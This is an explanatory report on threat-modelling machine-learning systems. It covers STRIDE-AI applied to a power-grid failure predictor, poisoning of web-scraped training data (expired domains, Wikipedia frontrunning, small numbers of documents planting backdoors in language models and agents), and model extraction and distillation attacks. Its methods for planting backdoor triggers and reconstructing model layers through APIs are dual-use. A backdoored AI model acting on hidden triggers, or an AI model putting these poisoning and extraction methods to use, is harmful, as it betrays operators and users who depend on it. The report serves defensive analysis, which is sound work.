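Sensors at each power station send readings, such as voltage, current, frequency and alarms, to a data logger on the site. The logger, whose security depends on a protected component called a root of trust, signs the data and forwards them to a receiver in Light Source's network. There, an anonymising program removes metadata and sends the readings to TOREADOR. Training data carry dummy metadata, which the program does not remove. TOREADOR stores the data it receives and uses them to train and validate a model or to make predictions. The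 predictions go back to Light Source, where employees examine them on a dashboard and may replace a component before it fails.

Khalifa University's course slides on the method reduce the system to sensors that send input, an ingestor that collects data, and a library that trains the model. Following the slides, the analyst adds login checks, permissions, trust boundaries and entry points to this diagram. The natural boundaries are between the remote sites and Light Source's network, between Light Source and TOREADOR, and between employees and the dashboard. An attacker could enter through a logger at an unguarded site, the receiver, TOREADOR's connector, the dashboard login, or the channel that returns predictions.

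In the 2021 analysis, Mauri and Damiani identified nine assets and attached 26 threats to them.

| Asset in the case | Threats |
|---|---|
| Excess raw data | Spoofing, tampering |
| Raw data, streamed | Spoofing, tampering |
| Raw data, in batches | Spoofing, tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Training data, streamed | Spoofing, tampering |
| Training and validation data, streamed | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, elevation of privilege |
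| Input data, streamed | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation |
| Model parameters and hyper-parameters | Tampering, repudiation |
| Predictions, streamed | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, denial of service |
| Predictions, in batches | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

Information disclosure is not in this table, but the course slides include it, with an attacker who eavesdrops on the connection between the sensors and the ingestor to steal training data.

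### The training data stream, step by step

Mauri and Damiani apply the whole method to one asset, the stream of training data from Light Source to TOREADOR. It counts as labelled data, meaning that each example comes with the right answer, which here is presumably whether the equipment later failed.

Labelled data are meant to let a model learn from the labels. They fail if enough items are missing or false, or if enough labels are wrong. These failures compromise integrity and authenticity, so the table lists tampering and spoofing as the threats.

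The expert then works with the system's developers to draw a tree of the ways each threat could happen in that system. Spoofing means posing as Light Source to TOREADOR, or as TOREADOR to Light Source. The attacker needs either a connection without authentication or stolen credentials. TOREADOR supports two-factor login, but if Light Source's staff have only a username and password, an attacker could crack or phish those.

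The tampering tree has one branch for injecting false items and another for modifying genuine ones, which includes flipping their labels. The expert can delete the injection branch, because the data loggers sign every reading and a false item would have no valid signature. The slides call removing the branches that a control blocks "tree pruning". But the signature does not protect the labels, because Light Source adds them after the logger signs the reading. An attacker could leave every measurement intact and change "failed" to "healthy", and the next model would learn to treat the signs of a coming failure as normal.

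This is the best result in the case study. Asking how labelled data can fail leads a reviewer to examine the labels, and then the point where they enter the system. Without that question, a reviewer who saw signed data might reasonably have considered tampering solved.

Finally, the expert ranks the threats with DREAD, giving each a score out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the stream averages 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both "medium". Rating spoofing two points higher on one of the five items would erase the difference. Mauri and Damiani concede that such ratings are subjective and use them only as a quick first estimate. In the course slides, a similar attack, substitution of training data in transit, has a damage score of 3, described as high, while tampering scored 7 for damage in the paper. The slides may use a different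 scale, but this is the problem Shostack complained of.

Tampering with the trained model has the highest score in the 2022 paper, 5.2. Someone with remote access to the platform could force the model to run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, doubling its running time, so that predictions are out of date when they arrive. Many analysts would call this denial of service, because the harm is delay.

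### The controls

The case study is weaker on controls. The signatures and TOREADOR's two-factor login were already in place. The slides add encryption between the sensors and the ingestor, and surveillance of the sensor sites in case someone gets physical access to a logger's root of trust. None of these controls stops someone inside Light Source's platform from flipping labels. A second signature covering both the label and the reading would protect them in transit, but it wouldn't stop someone from changing the label before Light Source signs it.

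Mauri and Damiani do not cover how to choose controls in their 2021 paper, but they propose a distributed ledger (a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed) as a general solution. A ledger would help show who changed a label, but not whether the original label was right.

Mauri's doctoral thesis, *Data Partitioning and Compensation Techniques for Secure Training of Machine Learning Models*, describes a more direct defence. The defence divides the training data among several models and takes a majority vote, so an attacker has to corrupt more than one model. Mauri tested it on a standard collection of handwritten digits, flipping up to a quarter of the training labels. It doesn't depend on knowing who changed the labels or how, so it suits the branch that the signatures don't block.

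### The same stream under plain STRIDE

On a data flow diagram, the training stream is an arrow from Light Source's anonymising program to TOREADOR's connector. STRIDE per element gives tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for the arrow, and all six threats for the process at each end. That makes 15 candidate threats, compared with two in STRIDE-AI.

The longer list includes everything on the shorter one, with tampering on the data flow and spoofing at both ends. It also includes information disclosure, so an analyst using plain STRIDE would find the eavesdropping threat that the nine-asset table omits. The analyst would probably examine this data flow early because it crosses from one organisation to another.

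Plain STRIDE gives less help in working out what tampering would mean. An analyst might see the signatures, recommend an encrypted connection and stop there. Many analysts would not look closely inside Light Source's own platform, where the labels enter. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack also would not expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover evasion unless the analysts had special training. Microsoft's own guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, warns that STRIDE can miss flaws that an analyst would find only by thinking like an attacker.

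Special training may be enough, however. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes a plain STRIDE analysis of a system that detects pedestrians in images. The diagram showed the suppliers of images and ready-made models as outside parties, and a data scientist took part in the sessions. The team identified the risk that someone could impersonate the model supplier and deliver a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. So STRIDE-AI's main advantage is that it provides in writing some of what a data scientist would contribute, which matters most to teams without one.

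### How much depends on the list of assets?

Analysts ask no questions about an asset that is not on the list. In the Light Source case, the most important finding concerns the labelling step, which none of the nine assets represents. The expert reached that finding through the training stream, by knowing how the platform worked. The training library isn't on the list either, although Mauri and Damiani mention that it would need integrity, authenticity and availability. They accept that listing assets is a continuing task and that nobody can identify every failure at the first attempt.

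The choice of properties also depends on the analyst. In the general table, model parameters face disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the case study, parameters and hyper-parameters together face tampering and repudiation. Both choices are reasonable, so two analysts who followed the method could produce lists with no threats in common.

For a master's thesis at the State University of Londrina in Brazil, Messas (2024, *sAIfe*) applied STRIDE-AI to the model in another application. He classed it as a deployed model, and the table returned all six threats, the same result plain STRIDE gives for any process. He found it hardest to work out how each threat could happen, because the tables offered little more than generic examples, and he complained that the method supplied no remedies. This outside evidence about the method overall is weak, because he tried it on only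 one component and was comparing it with his own method. But the step he found hardest is also the one in which the Light Source expert discovered the problem with the labels.

Relying on a plain diagram has a similar weakness, since an analyst can leave out a component as easily as an asset. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods, lists dependence on diagram quality among STRIDE's known faults. With a standard list of 18 assets, the analyst can at least check the diagram against the list. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) builds on the same idea.

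### Software categories and statistical failures

The more serious objection is that the six categories describe attacks on software, while a model can fail because of what its data contain. In the bank's fraud service, for example, the stored payments are labelled data, and one of the failures listed for such data is that the set contains too many false examples. A team that asked how this could happen might well think of the fraudster who makes honest purchases to mislead the next model, so the failure analysis can find the attack that plain STRIDE missed.

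The next step can lose it again, because integrity, like tampering in plain STRIDE, covers only *unauthorised* changes. Under a literal reading, there is no threat to record. *TRACE* makes a related criticism of STRIDE, that its categories don't specify who is acting or whether the action was authorised.

Failures without an attacker fit even less well. Suppose Light Source trains its model mostly on new equipment, and the model overlooks faults in old equipment. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the outputs are clearly better than random noise, so the model is "available" by the definition in the table. Mauri and Damiani's commentary adds that an available model must have learnt an essentially correct boundary between categories. By that standard the model fails, but the threat is then classed as denial of service, which would lead most security teams to look for an overloaded server.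 Mauri and Damiani treat badly written requirements the same way, though they acknowledge that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements.

Messas's results suggest that the labels do mislead people in practice. He described a threat for each of the six STRIDE categories but left out evasion, one of the main attacks on machine learning. Mauri and Damiani list it among the known attacks on deployed models. His spoofing and elevation of privilege threats are also nearly the same. In both, someone poses as an authorised user and gets predictions they should not have.

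These problems are a good reason to keep the failures in the final record, even where no STRIDE category fits. An analyst who discards them after the translation loses the part of STRIDE-AI that is specific to machine learning. Another response is to add categories. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh, for attacks on AI agents.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) instead reinterpret the existing letters in an unrelated framework, also called *STRIDE-AI*. For example, they treat elevation of privilege as getting a model to ignore its safety training. They also add a six-phase assessment with a web tool. Their evidence comes from one chatbot in a test environment, where the success rate of 50 attack prompts fell from 80% to 15% after they added defences. This result is better evidence for those defences than for the method for finding threats.

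## Data poisoning in a training set collected from the web

The bank and Light Source trained their models on data from their own customers and equipment. Developers of large image and language models take much of their training data from the public web. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much of that data an attacker could control and how much would be enough to change a model.

### From web page to model

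The owner of a web page publishes text or images. Some dataset maintainers then publish only an index of web addresses, often with a caption for each image, because sharing the images themselves would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the content from those addresses. Other datasets are snapshots, for which a curator such as Wikipedia or Common Crawl (a very large public archive of web pages) copies pages at intervals and developers download the copies. In both cases, someone filters the material, and the developer stores what is left and trains the model on it.

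| Element | Who controls it | Does data cross a trust boundary to reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Its owner, and anyone the owner allows to edit or comment | Yes, for edits and comments |
| Index of links | The dataset's maintainer | Yes |
| Crawler or downloader | A curator or the developer, often with a third party's software | Yes |
| Filter | Usually the developer | Yes, if a curator did the crawling |
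| Stored dataset | The developer | No |
| Training job | The developer | No |
| Model | The developer | No |

If the dataset is an index of web pages, the data flow diagram needs two arrows leaving each page. The maintainer reads the page while building the index, and the developer's downloader reads it again months or years later. The diagram doesn't show time, so an analyst can easily overlook that the page's content or owner may have changed between the two reads.

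Attackers can also poison documents that a finished model looks up to answer a question, or tamper with ready-made models or libraries, but these threats enter a system by other routes.

### Buying an expired domain

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could replace an image after the dataset's maintainer has indexed it but before a developer downloads it. When the holder of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can take over the lease and put any image at an address that the index still lists. Every developer who downloads the dataset after that receives the new image with the old caption. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

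The attack would have been cheap. LAION-400M is an index of about 400 million captioned images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of photographs of faces.

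To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

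STRIDE per element would list spoofing as a threat for the page owner, which describes this attack fairly well. But the usual remedy, checking that the site is authentic, doesn't help because the buyer is the rightful holder of the domain and can get a valid security certificate for it, as Carlini and colleagues did for theirs.

### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and publishes snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

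It is easy to predict when the snapshot program will copy an article, because it works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. From past edit records, the researchers could usually predict the time to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for further uncertainty, they assumed that an attacker could act within an hour of the copying. About 32% of the edits that volunteers undo last longer than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Most of the 35 other language editions they studied were more exposed, one at 25.3%.

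The researchers made no edits, and their estimate leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. They concede that an attacker probably couldn't reach the estimated 6.5%. Altering a few chosen articles is much more realistic and requires only the permissions that any editor has.

### What the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six, including LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

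The response may have been patchy partly because enforcing hashes means discarding a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose the other 1.8 million, most of which had presumably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing.

Governments have since taken up the advice. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued joint guidance on securing AI data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance warns of both attacks by name and recommends hashes, records of where data came from, and certification by data and model providers.

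### How many documents are enough?

The Berryville Institute asked what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. Much of the research on language models also measured poisoning attacks by this fraction, and a typical experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through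 each training set. Including repeats and some runs on half or double the usual amount of text, they trained 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. At every model size, 100 documents were too few for a reliable backdoor and 250 were enough. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

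If an attacker needs about 250 documents for both the smallest and the largest model, a larger dataset is easier to poison, because it draws on more pages that the attacker might control. A common argument concludes the opposite, that the attack becomes less likely as datasets grow, because it assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training text. At the average length of the team's poisoned documents, a share of 0.1% would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

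The analyst can estimate how many poisoned documents will reach the training set and compare this with the number the attack needs. If an attacker tries to plant text on *N* pages, and each attempt has a probability *p* of reaching the training set, the expected number of poisoned documents is *N* × *p*.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated *p* for comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these gives a *p* of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting.

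This estimate overstates the number of comments needed, because an attacker can skip pages without comments. By the same figures, the attacker would then need only about 6,300 comments if the crawler visited every page. But the attack is harder than the estimate suggests in other ways. Many sites block automated comments, and 250 comments may not have the same effect as the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training, which Graf and colleagues found removes gibberish but leaves about two-thirds of planted false claims.

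### When the share still matters

An attacker may want to make a model worse in general rather than plant a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed

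Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For this kind of attack, the share is still the right measure, and adding clean data helps.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make a backdoor more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean lists written for other users. It answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, although the poisoned lists made up less than 5% of its fine-tuning data.

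They suggest this happens because a model trained only on poisoned examples has no evidence that the name matters, since every example contains it. Clean examples without the name provide the contrast. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which supports counting them.

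### Does a backdoor survive further training?

The 2025 experiment tested simple backdoors, and its largest model was small compared with commercial models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training set, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

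Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, went on to test a more harmful behaviour. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The backdoor survived when they then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With the most effective form of the backdoor, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest.

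However, 0.1% of that dataset is 100 million tokens. The researchers also tried smaller amounts with a less effective form of the attack, which worked on 20% of prompts at the full amount and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. So we can't assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues always used the same amount of training text, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text made the difference.

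Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they poisoned models to prefer one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean post-training reduced the difference to 2.6 points. The remaining effect was generally smaller in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The findings may differ because a brand preference affects ordinary answers, which post-training reshapes, while a backdoor stays inactive unless the trigger appears.

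### Assuming that the data are compromised

Well before these experiments, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its engineers, advised reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. The threat model should include the stores that hold training data and the machines that host them. Reviewers should ask who can contribute to the data, how the team would notice poisoning, whether it could trace a bad record to the point where it entered, and whether it could go back to an earlier model.

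One example is a company that trains on oil prices from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the site and changes the prices, and the company has no sign that its data are false. Hashes would not help much, because the prices are supposed to change. The guidance suggests monitoring the data every day for unusual shifts. That might catch crude changes to prices, but 250 poisoned documents in a web-scale dataset would hardly move any average.

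Shostack replied on the Shostack + Friends Blog in January 2020. He welcomed the guidance but thought some of its questions amounted to "Create a data flow diagram that includes your training data". He was puzzled that Microsoft had presented its advice as a change in how to view trust boundaries, since it seemed only to remind analysts to mark all of them. He also worried that a list of review questions would encourage teams to leave security until the end of a project. He reworded several questions for the design stage and added one about how the team will take on each new data source.

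Shostack is mostly right, because an analyst who draws the page, the index and the downloader separately, and writes down who controls each, has a good chance of asking what happens if a page gets a new owner. But drawing the training data is not always enough. The bank's diagram included the stored payments, and the search still missed the poisoning. Under Microsoft's assumption, the analyst would put a trust boundary between those payments and training, however respectable the source. The number of documents an attacker could plant is more useful than that assumption for deciding which of many suspect sources to check first.

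### Matching controls to elements

| Control | Where it applies | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Index and downloader | Content that someone swaps after indexing, including through an expired domain | Poison already on the page at indexing, such as a planted comment or a frontrunning edit |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Crawler | Most short-lived edits | Edits that no moderator notices, and expired domains |
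| Provenance records | Stored dataset | Nothing directly, but the developer can find and remove a bad source | Poison from a source that everyone trusts |
| Filtering | Filter | Gibberish, spam and some known attacks | Fluent text that resembles the rest of the data |
| Tests of the trained model | Model | Release of a model with a backdoor that the tests reveal | Backdoors whose trigger the testers don't try |

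Carlini and colleagues estimate that copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from frontrunning. A curator could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections trusted moderators make in that time. This would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch before release from about 50% to 90%. Neither change would work for Common Crawl, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare it with.

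Existing filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of documents with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with natural comments. The filters removed most of the planted comments, but only because they remove most pages with comments. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers use provenance records to give less weight to pages that accept anonymous comments. They also propose software that separates comments from the main text.

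Filters for poisoned data have a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a filter finds every poisoned example and raises no false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results on captioned images, across 19 versions of poisoning attacks. But its filter also discards good data when the training set contains no poison, and attackers who know how it works may be able to adapt.

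Ordinary tests of the finished model do little to detect backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after initial training, and a clean model scored 58.3%. The specialised test in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does better. When its operators specified which task to check, it flagged 61 to 64 of 108 models trained on poisoned instructions, depending on the run, and one of 30 clean models. It was weakest against small attacks, catching about a third of the models with the fewest poisoned examples.

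Since none of these controls can guarantee clean data or a clean model, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. For example, the operator can limit its permissions or require a person to approve risky commands. This works because a poisoned agent has to issue a command to do its damage. These checks would help the bank less, because its poisoned fraud model only has to approve a payment, which is part of its normal function.

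## Model extraction through the query interface, and theft of the weights

An attacker can copy the model in the bank's fraud service in two ways. Model extraction uses the answers the service sends to customers to build a copy, and weight theft takes the model file from the model store or from the scoring process that loads it.

Threat catalogues can blur the distinction between extracting a model through queries and stealing its weights. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists extraction twice, once among attacks on running models and again under intellectual property, where "Model Extraction/Theft" is a single entry. A firm that copied that entry into its risk register could easily assign it one control and consider the model protected.

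### Solving for the parameters

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker may need few answers from a model to copy it. They studied online services that trained a model on a customer's data and answered queries to it, often for a fee. Most of these services returned a confidence score with each prediction.

Logistic regression, a simple and popular kind of model, computes its score as

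*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*))

where the *x*'s describe the case, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is a constant. There are *n* + 1 unknowns. Rearranging gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

so each score provides one linear equation, and *n* + 1 scores for suitably different inputs are enough to solve for everything.

Suppose the bank's model used only two facts about a payment: the amount in hundreds of euros, and whether the device was new (1) or known (0). If the bank returned the probability of fraud with each decision, a fraudster would need three payments to extract the model.

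| Payment | Score | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200, known device | 0.119 | −2 | 2*w*₁ + *b* = −2 |
| €400, known device | 0.269 | −1 | 4*w*₁ + *b* = −1 |
| €200, new device | 0.500 | 0 | 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* = 0 |

The solution is *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 2 and *b* = −3. If the bank refuses payments that score above 0.5, the fraudster now knows that it accepts payments of up to €200 from a new device and up to €600 from a known one. A real bank would be harder to attack because it computes some inputs itself, such as the age of the account, which a customer can't set at will.

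In tests on public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy a binary logistic regression, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. At Google's prices at the time, this would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends on the number of input features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of records is no harder to copy. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy matched the original more than 99.9% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also copied models that they had trained in their own accounts on the live services of Amazon and BigML.

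Restricting a model's answers to "approve" or "refuse" makes extraction slower and more conspicuous but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still copy several kinds of model almost perfectly from such answers, but with up to 100 times as many queries.

### One layer of a production language model

A large language model has billions of parameters and no such simple set of equations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) still recovered the last layer of models that OpenAI sold access to.

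At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state. The last layer is a matrix **W** that turns those into *l* scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next token. For a prompt *p* with hidden state *g*(*p*), the vector of scores is

**z** = **W** · *g*(*p*)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

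Each output vector is therefore a long list of numbers, but it is always a weighted sum of the same *h* vectors. If *h* were 2, all the output vectors would lie on one plane, and an attacker who had two of them could write every later one as a weighted sum of those two. With a real model, the attacker sends many random prompts and stacks the output vectors in a matrix. The rank of that matrix is the largest number of vectors that can be picked from it without any being a weighted sum of the others. It rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches *h*. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model that the researchers used as a check, the rank stopped rising at 2,048, which is its true hidden dimension. Rounding errors slightly blur this limit, so in practice the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. The same calculation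 yields **W**, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

Commercial services did not return all the scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens, which developers used to encourage or suppress particular words. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token *R* that would normally come first. If *y* is a reported log-probability, then for each of the four tokens

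*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

Repeating this with other groups of four recovers the whole vector, apart from a constant that doesn't matter.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (two versions) | Found but not published | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates) |

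OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the sizes. It asked the researchers not to publish the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they did not try to extract that model's last layer. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed, refusing any query that uses both a logit bias and log-probabilities, makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

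The attack recovered only one layer of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further and no immediate practical use for that layer. The interfaces have changed since, and nobody would mount either attack today in its published form. But an analyst who labels an arrow on the diagram only "answers" can miss leaks like these, which came from a confidence score in 2016 and two convenient options in 2024. The diagram should therefore list what each answer contains and which settings the customer controls.

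### Copying the behaviour

A competitor can imitate a model without its parameters through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objects to rivals distilling its models secretly and on a large scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer, which produces worked examples for training.

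The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
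| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Other American developers were targets too. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI (2026) named six firms and said they had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and R1 had come out early that year.

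### Why each query looks legitimate

Anthropic published an approximation of the prompts it had seen, in which the user instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Thousands of honest customers write prompts like this. The request comes from an authorised account, contains nothing malicious and receives the answer the service is supposed to give. Checking each request individually at the trust boundary therefore gives no grounds for blocking it.

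The volume per account need not stand out either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 each, which a single developer's program could easily make. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, which is heavy but plausible use for a business. Resellers also mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

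Similarities between accounts exposed the campaigns. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic. Anthropic traced some of these accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

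A data flow diagram hides this threat because it shows "customer" as a single box. The analyst examines one customer's requests and finds them harmless, when thousands of customer accounts actually belong to one party. The usual check for information disclosure doesn't help, because the recipient has permission to read every answer. An analyst can catch the problem by also asking what someone could learn from a million exchanges across any flow that crosses the boundary.

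Some of the data never passes directly between the distiller and the provider. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises reports that labs bought users' transcripts from resellers and silently sent their own customers' requests to Claude. In both cases, the person asking may be a real user with a real purpose. The copying happens later, when someone else uses the answer, and the data-flow diagram does not show that step.

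### How much does the copying matter?

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. Covering the February accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, which is a fair question given how commonly developers distil models. The best answer is that Anthropic's complaint is based more on the false accounts and the breach of its terms than on the technique.

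The effect is less certain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the number of exchanges is a crude measure, because using another model's outputs well is a research problem, and training on them sometimes makes the new model worse. This seems right. The counts show how much text left Anthropic's servers, but nobody outside the accused labs can say how much that text improved their models. For a risk assessment, the counts are good evidence that the threat is likely but weak evidence of how much harm it does.

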